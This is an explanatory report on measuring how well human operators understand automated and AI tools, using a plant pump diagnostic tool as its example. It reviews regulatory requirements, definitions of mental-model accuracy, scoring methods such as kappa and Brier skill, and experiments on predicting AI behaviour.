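Operators may not need to understand every automatic system. Skraaning and colleagues point out that engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. "Seeing-into" transparency means that operators can observe what the automation is responsible for, what it is doing and how it works. "Seeing-through" transparency means that the automation works so smoothly that people do not notice it and feel they are dealing directly with the task. They propose three possible depths of comprehension for operators of future nuclear plants:

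- **Full comprehension:** operators understand in depth how the automation works internally.
- **Attainable comprehension:** the automation is otherwise opaque, but operators have the means to develop a simplified rationale for its decisions and actions, so that they can justify and trust them.
- **Minimal comprehension:** the automation is invisible to operators, in the seeing-through sense.

A low transparency score is not necessarily a defect. The best example is electronic stability control, which automatically compensates when a car loses traction during braking or steering. Few drivers could explain how it works, yet Skraaning and colleagues cite evidence that it saves thousands of lives a year. An explanation in the middle of a skid would only distract the driver, who does not have to approve what the system does. Plants also have automatic controls that make small, routine corrections.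 Showing how all of them work could overload operators, and testing operators on each would take up training time.

Minimal comprehension is reasonable only if the automation is reliable and operators do not have to step in after a failure without knowing what happened. Boeing wrongly assumed that flight software on the 737 MAX met these conditions, and faulty sensors triggered the software before two fatal crashes. The tool at pump B does not meet them either, because it is often wrong about diffusers and the operator has to make the decision.

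Skraaning and colleagues suggest that attainable comprehension may suit opaque AI, although they had found no existing design method for it. One drawback of their definition is that a rationale that helps an operator justify and trust a decision may do so even when the decision is wrong. For example, the rationale "Outlet pressure is low" sounds just as convincing on a debris night.

The three depths also don't clearly cover an operator who doesn't know the rationale for the tool's diagnoses but has learned from experience when to check them.

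### What the law and regulators require

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those used as safety components in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The pump tool would be covered only if it counted as a safety component, which roughly means that it protects people or the physical integrity of the infrastructure. A tool that guards against a dangerous loss of cooling is more likely to qualify than one that only helps schedule repairs.

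Article 13 requires the provider, here the vendor, to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A vendor who knew that debris caused false diffuser alarms would have to disclose this.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The vendor must provide the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

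- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

This list is closer to what an operator needs than most of the scales. But Article 14 only requires the vendor to *enable* people to understand the system, and does not require anyone to check that they do. The Sandia criteria leave a similar gap between the mental model users can develop and the one they have. Knowing about automation bias also doesn't prove that an operator can resist it, since someone who describes the bias correctly in a classroom may still accept a false alarm on a night shift.

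Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not specify a test or a pass mark. For safety components of critical infrastructure, the vendor carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date covers safety components of critical infrastructure, because the Act lists them among its high-risk uses. The later date covers AI in products that EU product-safety laws already regulate.

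The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence is an EU checklist that developers use to assess their own systems. Winikoff and colleagues note that it includes a question on whether developers continuously survey users about whether they understand the system's decisions. Such a survey would record only what users believe they understand, so an operator who had never noticed a false alarm might well answer yes.

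The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance for certain uses of machine learning in aviation. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, note that it contains many objectives for operational explainability, which concerns explanations for people who use a system at work, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Under the guidance, developers should match the detail and timing of explanations to the user's task and expertise and to the urgency of the situation. These objectives apply to the explanations and set no minimum score for users' understanding, though a developer may need trials with users to show that the explanations work. Stroeve and colleagues also report that AI for cockpits and air traffic control rooms is still in research and development, so there is little operational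 experience for judging the guidance.

Nuclear regulators have so far offered principles and exercises. In 2024 the US, UK and Canadian regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which advises developers to consider human factors, the consequences of an AI failure and how much autonomy the system has. It creates no new requirements.

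The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's Regulatory Laboratory project, RegLab, studied AI for real-time monitoring of nuclear power plants, a subject close to the pump example. Its participants developed a use case and a mock case for the system's safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, then examined both in two workshops (*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, Nuclear News, 2026). The project released its report in 2026. The exercise can help regulators and companies prepare for a real application, but the agency does not license plants and cannot require them to test operators.

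None of these laws and documents requires anyone to measure what operators understand about an AI tool. Among the scales, only the Trust Readiness Levels explicitly combine evaluation by operators with a requirement that they understand the system's performance.

| Scale or rule | What it grades or requires | Who judges | Tests of operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Information and features for each group | Designer or other assessor | None |
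| SAT model | Information on the display | Interface designer | None needed to assign a tier |
| Explanation scorecard | Highest level of explanation offered | Developer or researcher | None |
| Scoresheet by Winikoff and colleagues | Types of explanation and their reliability | Developer or buyer | None |
| Human Readiness Levels | Design and testing for human use | Human factors specialists | Performance tests, with representative users required at levels 7 and 8 |
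| Trust Readiness Levels | Acceptance and understanding of performance | Designers, then testers, then operators | Direct evaluation above level 5 |
| Three depths of comprehension | How much operators should understand | Designer, when choosing an approach | None specified |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Information and design that make oversight possible | Vendor, for critical infrastructure | None specified |
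| EASA guidance | Explanations suited to the user and situation | EASA, using the developer's evidence | No required score for understanding |
| Joint nuclear regulators' paper | Principles for developers | Nobody, as it is not binding | None required |
| RegLab report | Lessons from a mock case | Nobody, as it is not binding | None required |

Under US nuclear regulation, the written examination for reactor operators already covers control and safety systems, including their failure modes. An examiner could also ask about the pump tool's failures, but would first need an accurate account of when it fails, and would have to update the questions whenever the vendor retrained the tool.

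## Theory: how a mental model's accuracy can be defined and scored

Before testing operators on the pump tool, an examiner must decide what counts as a right answer. Researchers have defined the accuracy of a mental model in at least four ways. An operator who can sketch the neural network but can't say which of the tool's diagnoses to doubt will score well under one definition and badly under another.

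Nobody can observe a mental model directly, whichever definition the examiner picks. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the psychologist Donald Norman distinguishes the target system, t; the conceptual model that engineers or teachers devise to represent it, C(t); the user's own mental model of it, M(t); and a researcher's reconstruction of the user's model, C(M(t)). An assessor infers C(M(t)) from what operators say and do, then compares it with C(t). A poor match may mean that the operator is wrong, that the assessor has misread the operator, or that the engineers' account is out of date, which is quite likely after the vendor retrains the pump tool.

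### Knowing the mechanism

Under a structural definition, a mental model is accurate if its parts and the links between them match those of the mechanism. This definition is the most intuitive, but accuracy in this sense often has little to do with how well people use a device. Norman watched experienced users solve arithmetic problems on several kinds of calculator. They always pressed CLEAR before a new problem, often several times, although only the simplest machine needed it. One user said that several registers had to be cleared. The habit added a keystroke or two but gave users one rule that worked on every machine. Norman concludes that mental models are usually not technically accurate but must be functional.

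Teaching structural knowledge has also had poor results in industrial training. *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) cites several independent studies of process control in which teaching operators the underlying theory did not improve their performance and sometimes made it worse. Scores on tests of fundamental understanding did not correlate significantly with performance either. In one study, electronics technicians knew the most theory and were worst at troubleshooting immediately after training, and three years later the pattern had reversed.

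Rouse and Morris think the courses taught theory in the wrong form, or without enough guidance on how to use it, but they do not conclude that theory is irrelevant. An experiment in Kieras and Bovair's *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* supports their view. People who had learned how a device worked inferred its operating procedures in almost the minimum time, while people without that knowledge reached similar procedures by trial and error. Kieras and Bovair found that knowing the mechanism helps when people can easily infer the operating steps from it. At pump B, knowing that the tool relies heavily on outlet pressure lets an operator work out that clogged screens might mislead it, whereas knowing how many layers the network has does not.

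Even useful structural knowledge may not help people catch errors. In *From Use to Oversight*, people who received a structural description of a writing assistant understood it better than others but left more grammatical errors in their letters.

The structure an operator has in mind is also hard to discover. Rouse and Morris describe process control operators whose explanations of what they would do differed from what they did, and air traffic controllers who struggled to put their "picture" of the traffic into words. An assessor can try to infer the mental model from behaviour, but infinitely many imperfect models are possible, and finding one that matches the operator's overall performance does not show that the operator holds it. Rouse and Morris also conjecture that measuring a mental model disturbs it. For example, an operator who is asked about clogged screens learns from the question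 that they matter. Rouse and Morris recommend giving up the search for the "true" mental model and concentrating on what is useful for design and training.

### True beliefs, and enough of them

An assessor can avoid drawing the whole mechanism by checking separate beliefs. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too much, too little, or just right?*, varied the soundness and completeness of an AI system's explanations and examined the effect on users' mental models. Roughly, an explanation is sound if its content is true and complete if it covers the whole system. The same two qualities can describe what an operator believes, and a simple way to put numbers on them is:

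soundness = true beliefs held / all beliefs held

completeness = true beliefs held / all true statements that matter for the task

Suppose the vendor and the plant agree on eight facts that operators need to know about the pump tool. An operator knows two of them: that debris causes false diffuser alarms and that the tool is slow to detect bearing wear in cold weather. The operator also wrongly believes that the tool never misses a motor fault. Soundness is 2/3 and completeness is 2/8.

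Both soundness and completeness scores are needed, because an operator can achieve perfect soundness by believing only that the tool is sometimes wrong, which is true of nearly every tool. Kulesza and colleagues' findings suggest that completeness matters more than soundness when designers choose what to explain. This may not apply to hazardous work, where one false belief can do more damage than several gaps. Operators who know nothing about the tool's record on motor faults have a reason to check, but they lose that reason if they come to believe the record is perfect.

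Soundness is also harder to test than completeness. An examiner can measure completeness by asking about the eight facts, but has no such list of the false beliefs an operator might hold. Some false beliefs come from earlier experience. Rouse and Morris cite physics students who kept mistaken ideas about motion after college courses had taught them the correct ones, perhaps because everyday experience seldom exposed the contradiction. Others come from true explanations. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) addresses users who infer incorrect information that an explanation did not convey, and proposes pairing explanations to compensate. For example, an operator who reads that outlet pressure weighed most in a diagnosis might infer that the tool ignores the motor. The examiner would have to guess such mistakes in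 advance, or let operators talk freely and record what they say.

Another drawback of counting beliefs is that a fact about debris counts as much as a fact about screen colours unless somebody assigns weights. Counting also treats every belief as firmly held, but Norman found that people are often unsure of their knowledge, even when it is correct, and that this doubt makes them more cautious. An operator who half-believes that the tool never misses a motor fault will probably behave differently from one who is certain.

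### Knowing which cases the tool gets wrong

The error boundary leads to a narrower definition, which ignores everything the operator believes except when the tool will fail. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write it as a function:

f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

Here x is an input, h(x) is the AI system's output for it, and f is true if the output is correct. The person's mental model is a second function:

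m : x′ → {T, F}

The mental model m gives the inputs on which the person trusts the system to be right, and it is accurate to the extent that it agrees with f. The prime on x′ marks that the person and the system may see different things. For example, the pump tool reads vibration to several decimal places, which the operator does not see, while the operator can look at the river, which the tool cannot.

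Bansal and colleagues find that a partly correct mental model can go wrong in two ways. Someone who over-generalises expects errors in too many cases, and so is likely to reject good diagnoses. For example, an operator who has seen false alarms on debris nights might distrust the tool whenever it rains. Someone who over-fits expects errors in too few cases and is likely to accept bad diagnoses, like an operator who distrusts the tool only in autumn because that is when the first false alarms occurred. An assessor who can tell which mistake an operator is making knows what to correct.

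Some error boundaries are easier to learn than others. A boundary is parsimonious if a person can describe it simply. For example, "wrong about diffusers when there is debris" is more parsimonious than "wrong about diffusers when there is debris and about bearings when it is cold". A boundary is also harder to learn when more features describe each case, because each extra feature adds rules that the operator might have to consider.

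Bansal and colleagues also call a boundary stochastic if no rule separates the errors cleanly from the successes. Suppose the pump tool gives a wrong diagnosis on four debris nights out of five, depending on how much debris has reached the screens, but the operator can see only that the river is dirty. The operator's best rule is to expect an error on every debris night, and that rule will still be wrong on one debris night in five. A fair test would therefore compare the operator with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information. If that prediction is poor, a gauge on the screens would help more than further training.

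Operators may also think about a tool's abilities instead of separate cases, for example that it is strong on bearings and weak on hard diffuser cases. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) represents such expectations with item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate a person's ability and each question's difficulty. This approach suits operators who have too little experience with any one kind of fault to have formed a rule about it.

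### Knowing what the controls will do

Researchers define accuracy more strictly for systems that people operate with buttons and modes. The operator's model may be much simpler than the system, but it must never mislead the operator about which actions are possible or what may happen next.

Consider an ordinary controller for the spare pump, with no AI in it. It has three states:

- **Stopped:** pressing START takes it to Running.
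- **Running:** pressing STOP takes it back to Stopped. If the motor overheats, the pump trips, meaning that it stops by itself, and the controller goes to Locked.
- **Locked:** START does nothing. Pressing RESET takes the controller to Stopped.

The operator's mental model has only two states, Stopped and Running. The operator assumes a trip leads to Stopped, because the pump is stationary and the panel looks the same after a trip as after a normal stop. The model works for months. Then pump B fails on a hot night, the operator starts the spare, and it trips. After several minutes the motor has cooled and the operator presses START again, but nothing happens. The operator believes the controller is in Stopped when it is in Locked, and may waste time looking for an electrical fault while the condenser loses cooling.

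This is a mode error, an action that would be right in the state the operator thinks the system is in but is wrong in its actual state. It results from mode confusion, which Combéfis and Pecheur define in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction* as the user thinking that the system is doing one thing while it is doing another.

Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014), in *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, turn the requirement into mathematics. They represent both the system and the mental model as graphs of states joined by actions. Commands are actions by the user, observations are actions of the system that the user can see, and internal actions are invisible to the user. The distinction matters for whether people can control a system, a question on which they cite earlier work by Heymann and Degani. A mental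 model H allows "full control" of a system S if, after every sequence of commands and observations that both graphs can follow:

Ac(S) = Ac(H) and Ao(S) ⊆ Ao(H)

Ac is the set of commands possible at that point, and Ao is the set of possible observations. The operator must know exactly which commands will work and must expect every observation that can occur, but may also expect a few that can't. In the example, after the sequence START, trip, the real controller has Ac = {RESET} but the operator's model has Ac = {START}, so the model fails.

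Adding a third state, "stopped after a trip", would repair the operator's model. Training can supply this state, since the operator can see the trip and remember it. But suppose the controller locks after some trips and not others, depending on a motor temperature that the panel does not show. After the same START and trip, the only command that works is sometimes START and sometimes RESET. The operator's model has a single state at that point, so it cannot match both. No amount of training can then produce a mental model that gives full control, and the plant has to add a lamp to the panel. The first case is a training problem and the second is a design problem, a distinction that few other methods draw as clearly.

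Combéfis and colleagues' algorithms also generate the smallest full-control model for a given system, which a plant could use to write a manual or plan a course. If no such model exists, the analysis produces an example of an interaction that goes wrong. This is a form of formal verification, which Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu's *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* describes as proving mathematically whether a suitably scaled model of a system has a desirable property. Unlike a log of surprises, the proof covers every sequence of events in the model.

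But the proof concerns a model on paper, and somebody still has to find out whether operators hold that model. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) mentions a proposal by Crow and colleagues to construct mental models from questionnaires and refine them until they reach the smallest safe one, but describes extracting an accurate mental model from a person as still a challenge. The method of Combéfis and colleagues also does not account for distracted operators missing observations. Finally, full control concerns only what the operator can do, so an operator may know exactly what START will do and still start a pump with a cracked diffuser.

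### Turning predictions into scores

The error-boundary definition is best suited to scoring, because an assessor can show operators a set of cases and compare their predictions with what happened. Operators can predict either the tool's output or whether the output will be correct. Predictions of the output are easier to score, since nobody has to open the pump to learn the true fault, but they are less informative. An operator who mistakes clogged screens for a diffuser fault may correctly predict that the tool will report a diffuser fault without realizing that the report is wrong.

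In both cases the simplest score is agreement:

A = number of predictions that match / number of cases

Agreement (A) can be the same for an operator who would catch most of the tool's mistakes and one who would catch none. Suppose the tool is right in 190 of 200 cases and wrong in 10. A trusting operator expects it to be right every time, so 190 of 200 predictions match and A is 95%, even though the operator foresees none of the errors. A more selective operator predicts 16 errors, of which 8 occur, and misses 2 others. That operator is wrong about 8 correct outputs and 2 incorrect ones, so A is also 95%.

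The cause is that errors are rare, so anyone who always predicts success will usually be right. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

E is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the operator predicts success and how often the tool succeeds. For the trusting operator, E = 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95, so κ = 0, the same as for random guessing. The selective operator predicts success in 92% of cases, so E = 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.878 and κ is about 0.59. A κ of zero does not prove that the operator is at fault, because the tool's errors may be impossible to predict from what the operator can see.

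Yes-or-no predictions discard the doubt that Norman observed. If operators instead give a probability q that each output will be correct, the assessor can use the Brier score, which originated in weather forecasting:

B = average of (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the output was correct and 0 if it was not, and a lower score is better. The trusting operator gives 100% every time and scores 0.050. The selective operator might give 40% for the 16 doubtful cases and 99% for the rest, and score 0.031. An operator who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Both operators look good by comparison, so the raw score again makes the trusting operator look better than they are.

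A better benchmark is somebody who knows the tool's overall success rate and nothing else. Such a person would give 95% every time and score 0.0475. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, since the tool is indeed right 95% of the time, yet it contains no information about which cases will fail. The Brier skill score measures improvement over it:

skill = 1 − B / 0.0475

The trusting operator's skill is −0.05, slightly worse than knowing only the average. The selective operator's is 0.35.

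None of these scores reflects what the mistakes cost. An assessor can add this by assigning a gain G for each correct output the operator accepts, a loss L for each incorrect one, and zero for each case the operator checks independently:

payoff = G × (correct outputs accepted) − L × (incorrect outputs accepted)

Bansal and colleagues' game with the boxes pays 4 cents for accepting a right answer from the AI and deducts 16 for accepting a wrong one. At these stakes, if both operators accept whatever they expect to be right, the trusting operator earns 600 cents and the selective one 696, out of a possible 760. The trusting operator still gets 79% of the maximum without foreseeing any of the AI's errors, because the stakes are mild.

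| Score | Trusting operator | Selective operator | Does it show that the trusting operator foresees no errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95% | 95% | No |
| Errors foreseen | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Yes |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Brier score | 0.050 | 0.031 | Only beside a benchmark |
| Brier skill score | −0.05 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Payoff, gain 4 and loss 16 | 600 of 760 | 696 of 760 | Only partly |
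| Payoff, gain 1 and loss 100 | −810 of 190 | −18 of 190 | Yes |

The last row uses stakes closer to those of a plant, where the loss from accepting one bad diagnosis might be a hundred times the gain from accepting a good one. Even the selective operator now has a slight net loss. Accepting an output is worthwhile only if the chance that it is correct exceeds L / (G + L), which is 80% in the game and 99.0% here. Of the outputs that the selective operator accepts, 98.9% are correct, just below the threshold. The same mental model can therefore be good enough for one task and inadequate for another.

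An operator who checked every case would score zero and beat both of them while knowing nothing about the tool. Payoff therefore measures how well operators decide, which can reflect caution rather than understanding. A plant owner may care most about decisions, but an assessor who wants to know what operators understand should also report the share of errors foreseen and the share of correct outputs wrongly doubted. For the selective operator, these are 8 of 10 and 8 of 190. These shares are also easier to explain to a shift supervisor than kappa.

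### Controllers, classifiers and language models

The control definition fits a rule-based controller, because engineers can write out its states and compare them with a model of what the operator believes. Structural accuracy is also a realistic aim for a controller with three states. But size soon becomes a problem, even for rule-based controllers. When Combéfis and colleagues applied their method to an autopilot from a NASA prototyping tool, the method could not handle the full model.

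For a trained classifier such as the pump tool, the error boundary fits better than full control. The tool chooses from a short list of faults, so an inspection can usually establish whether it was right. A formal comparison is much harder, partly because there are so many possible inputs. If each of the tool's four readings had only 100 possible values, there would be 100 million combinations at a single moment, and more once trends over time were included. Even computing the output for all of them would not reveal the error boundary, because checking whether a diagnosis is true requires evidence from the pump itself. An assessor has to estimate the boundary from a sample of confirmed cases, and do it again after the tool is retrained. Full control remains useful for the buttons and alarms around the classifier.

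For a large language model, the assessor must also decide what counts as an error. Suppose the model summarises the maintenance log for the incoming shift. Misspelling a technician's name and leaving out last week's diffuser repair are both mistakes, but only the omission could affect a decision about pump B. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that methods developed for classifiers do not transfer easily to generated text, which can be imperfect in many ways.

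Their solution is to score the consequences of users' choices. Users see a machine translation of a French recording and an English question about it. They can request a professional translation of any sentence, and a separate question-answering program then answers from the resulting text. A correct answer earns up to 12 points, less a deduction for each professional translation requested, and an incorrect answer loses 6. The researchers also calculate regret, the gap between the points earned and the maximum possible. Users score well by finding the few sentences whose errors matter. Because a fixed program answers the question, users' general knowledge does not affect the result. But the score depends on the question, so users lose no points for missing a serious mistranslation that does not affect the answer.

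A language model's error boundary is also hard for a person to learn. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, describe language models' intelligence as "jagged", with superhuman performance on some tasks and brittle, often opaque failures on others. They argue that mental models carried over from deterministic machines and from human teamwork misdescribe such systems. In Bansal and colleagues' terms, the error boundary is not parsimonious and is partly random. The same question may also produce a different answer the second time. An operator can therefore forecast only a probability, and the Brier score suits such forecasts better than simple agreement does.

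The control definition applies again, in a limited form, to language models that act as agents. The workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a project's ignore list. If the belief is false, the user may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company. The mistake is about what the agent can do, which is often a short list of permissions. A plant can list the files a control-room agent may read and the equipment it may command, and check whether operators know the list, even though nobody can write out every sentence the agent might produce.

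## Experiments that test whether people can predict an AI system

To calculate a kappa or a Brier score, an assessor has to collect predictions from operators. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) catalogues measures for this and related purposes. It includes rating scales that researchers can use as they stand. For mental models, it instead offers several methods and sets out the strengths and weaknesses of each.

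Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. They found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. Some studies evaluated how people understood a particular system, while others explored popular beliefs about a whole class of systems. Only the first kind of study would help at pump B, because an operator's opinion of AI in general reveals little about whether they know of the debris problem.

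The review also found studies in which people understood AI through analogies or as if it were a person. An operator who thinks of the pump tool as an apprentice may expect it to learn from last week's false alarm, but it will not unless somebody retrains it. A test that covers only inputs and outputs could miss that belief. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues write in a workshop proposal that the methods make different assumptions about what counts as a mental model, which makes results hard to compare.

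### How the methods work

In the simplest test, operators predict the tool's output. The assessor picks recorded cases that the operators have not seen, shows them the readings but not the diagnosis, and asks what the tool reported. The assessor then checks their answers against the plant's logs. This test is easy to run, but operators can do well by diagnosing the pump themselves and assuming that the tool agrees with them. If their own diagnoses are good, this strategy fails only when the tool is wrong.

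In a harder version of the test, the assessor takes a real case, lowers the outlet pressure, leaves the other readings alone and asks the operator whether the tool's diagnosis will change. The assessor then checks the prediction by running a copy of the tool on the altered readings. This shows which readings the operator thinks affect the tool's diagnosis, but the altered readings may describe a pump that is almost impossible, such as one at full pressure whose motor draws no current. The test also doesn't show whether the operator knows when the diagnosis is true.

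To test whether operators can spot the AI system's errors, the assessor shows them the readings and the system's diagnosis, and asks whether the diagnosis is correct. The assessor must know the true fault in each case. Errors are rare, so the assessor will probably include more of them than operators see at work. Operators may notice this and become more suspicious than on an ordinary shift, so the test may overstate how many errors they would normally catch.

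In a think-aloud test, the operator says what they are thinking as they work through a case, and the assessor later classifies the statements. This can reveal mistaken beliefs that the assessor would not have thought to ask about. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes the usual alternatives as structured interviews and questions asked during a task. Questions direct the operator's attention, but thinking aloud takes time that the operator might not have during a real fault, and people may leave out what they do without thinking. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that records of how people play a game with an AI can reveal their mental models, in addition to what they consciously report.

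Operators can also draw the tool as a diagram, with its inputs on one side and its diagnoses on the other. A drawing quickly reveals some errors, such as including a sensor on the intake screens that the tool does not have. But an arrow from "outlet pressure" to "diffuser fault" does not show how far the pressure must fall before the tool diagnoses a fault. An operator who draws the tool as an empty box may also still know which nights to distrust it.

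Assessors often score an operator's drawing or explanation by comparing it with an expert's. The expert draws the same diagram or answers the same questions, and the operator's score depends on how closely the two match. This rewards operators for thinking like the expert. If the expert is the vendor's engineer, who has never watched the tool in use when there is debris at night, an operator who knows about debris will lose marks for including it.

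The quickest method is to ask operators how well they understand the tool, but their answers measure only their confidence.

### Good predictions from the wrong model

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could predict a system's behavior and compared the results with how those people thought it worked. They recruited 1,250 people online in the United States and randomly assigned each person to one of 25 algorithms that rank political posts on social media. Some were simple, such as one that put the most-liked posts first. Others relied on large AI models, including one that used GPT-4o to rate each post's writing quality.

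Participants first saw posts that the algorithm had ranked very high or very low, with no description of the algorithm. They then guessed which of two new posts it would rank higher, and learned after each guess whether they were right. In the final test they made the same kind of guess without feedback. They also described in their own words how they thought the algorithm worked.

Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm only if its concept was "available" (it comes readily to mind), "compact" (people can treat it as a single idea) and "aligned" (people and the algorithm apply it in the same way). Five of the 25 algorithms had all three properties, and people predicted these with 85% accuracy. Their accuracy on the other 20 was 54%, barely better than the 50% they would get by guessing. Accuracy was 79.6% for the least predictable of the five and 61.6% for the most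 predictable of the other 20, so the two groups did not overlap.

Complexity mattered much less. People predicted GPT-4o's ratings of writing quality well but did poorly at predicting a simple count of first-person pronouns, because few of them thought of pronouns. This supports the view that an operator can predict a neural network without understanding its weights. The 85% probably overstates how well an operator would do, because each pair contained posts that the algorithm had ranked far apart, and an operator also has to judge borderline cases.

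Two of the researchers then rated how closely each description matched the real algorithm. People whose description matched completely had predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly, and those with a strong but incomplete match had predicted 90%. Those whose description was completely wrong averaged 55%. So people who knew the rule could nearly always apply it, but few people found it. Only 133 of the 1,250 people gave a description that matched strongly or completely, and 125 of those 133 had one of the five predictable algorithms.

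About 8% of participants, or roughly 100 people, predicted at least 80% of the pairs correctly although their description matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. Even if all 133 people who described the algorithm well also scored at least 80%, this group would make up about 43% of the high scorers. An assessor who took a score of 80% as proof of an accurate mental model would have been wrong about these 100 people.

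Most of these people had probably found a different rule that happened to give mostly the same answers as the real one. Ranking the posts by retweets gave the same answer as ranking them by likes in every pair. One participant always chose the post with fewer words and scored 87%, although the algorithm used a formula based on likes, retweets and views. Two people with the pronoun algorithm got nearly perfect scores by giving a lower rank to posts that were 15 to 17 days old. Their rule would probably fail on posts from another month.

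The same thing could happen at pump B if an operator believes that rain makes the tool unreliable. Rain usually washes debris into the river, so this operator would do well in a test that used last winter's records. But on a dry day when a dam upstream releases debris, the same operator would accept a false diffuser alarm. An assessor could discover the mistake by including cases with debris but no rain, or by asking the operator to explain each prediction.

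An explanation can mislead an assessor too. Some participants who wrote poor descriptions may have understood more than they wrote. For example, few people described the writing-quality algorithm completely, although they predicted it well. Other descriptions were too vague for any case to disprove. More than 50 people said they added features to their theory after wrong guesses, and many ended with a list, such as views, retweets, date and topic, without explaining how these combined. Similarly, an operator who listed every sensor at the pump might sound well informed in an interview without explaining how the tool combines the readings.

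Popowski and colleagues caution that predicting a system's errors and explaining the system require different things from predicting its behaviour. Their participants predicted what an algorithm would do but never had to judge whether its ranking was right. If an algorithm ranks posts by writing quality, someone can predict the ranking by judging the writing themselves, without knowing which posts GPT-4o misjudges. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people who predict outputs well would also recognise a false diffuser alarm.

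### Predicting when a system will fail

In 2019, Bansal and colleagues used a box game as an early test of whether people know when an AI is wrong. Workers made money only by learning which boxes the AI, Marvin, got wrong. The researchers had designed Marvin's errors, so they knew the right choice in every round. But they used the workers' performance as an indicator of their mental models, and performance also depends on how cautious people are.

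*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* used a more direct test, in which people predicted how accurate an AI would be in each round of 12 trivia questions and earned more the closer they came. This measures whether people know how accurate the AI is overall, but not whether they know where it will make mistakes, since someone can correctly expect nine right answers without knowing which three will be wrong.

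Han and colleagues adapted the box game to speech translation. Instead of working out the answer themselves, participants could give up points for a professional translation. Forty-five people recruited online each worked through 16 French passages. In 11 of these, the machine translation contained an error that led the question-answering program to a wrong answer, and in the other five it did not. Accepting every machine translation would have scored 5 × 12 − 11 × 6 = −6 points, and requesting a professional translation every time would have scored zero. Participants averaged 45, so they had some idea which translations to replace.

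People with intermediate or fluent French also improved with practice. Those with basic French fell further below the best possible score as the test went on, because they replaced more and more sentences to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer. An assessor who counted only the bad translations they accepted might have mistaken this growing caution for learning.

Participants improved most at spotting incomplete or unnatural sentences, and errors caused by noisy or similar-sounding speech. They had more trouble learning that the system was worse at sports than at science. So they found it easier to notice an odd output than to learn where the system was weak. That is discouraging for pump B, because a false diffuser alarm looks exactly like a true one, so the operator has to know that the tool is weak when there is debris.

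Each participant worked under one of three conditions, with 15 people in each.

| Help offered | Average score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript of the French speech | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Likely errors highlighted | 38.5 | 70.0% |

People who saw highlighted errors got the most questions right but earned the least, because they often paid to replace whatever the software had highlighted. Han and colleagues conclude that the highlights raised accuracy without helping people develop a good mental model. A plant that judged operators only by their share of correct decisions would have ranked these people first. The highlighting program had access to a correct version of the text, so highlights in everyday use would be less reliable.

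The transcript helped people with intermediate French, whose average score rose from 30 to 57, but fluent speakers did worse with it (54) than with no help (71). Han and colleagues suggest that fluent speakers may have read the transcript instead of listening carefully. Each average comes from only five or six people, so other experiments would have to repeat the pattern before anyone relied on it.

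### Passing a knowledge test

A written test on how the tool works may not be enough, as the experiment in *From Use to Oversight* shows. The researchers recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants and tested them in person. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use an assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it generated and filtered its suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for an invented job. The researchers had altered the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammar mistake.

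People who saw the longer video did better on questions about how the assistant worked. But their letters needed moderately more corrections per word, and they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Most people in both groups told the interviewers that they had noticed some mistakes, so the difference was not because the mistakes were hard to see. The researchers suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent and so encouraged people to trust it too much.

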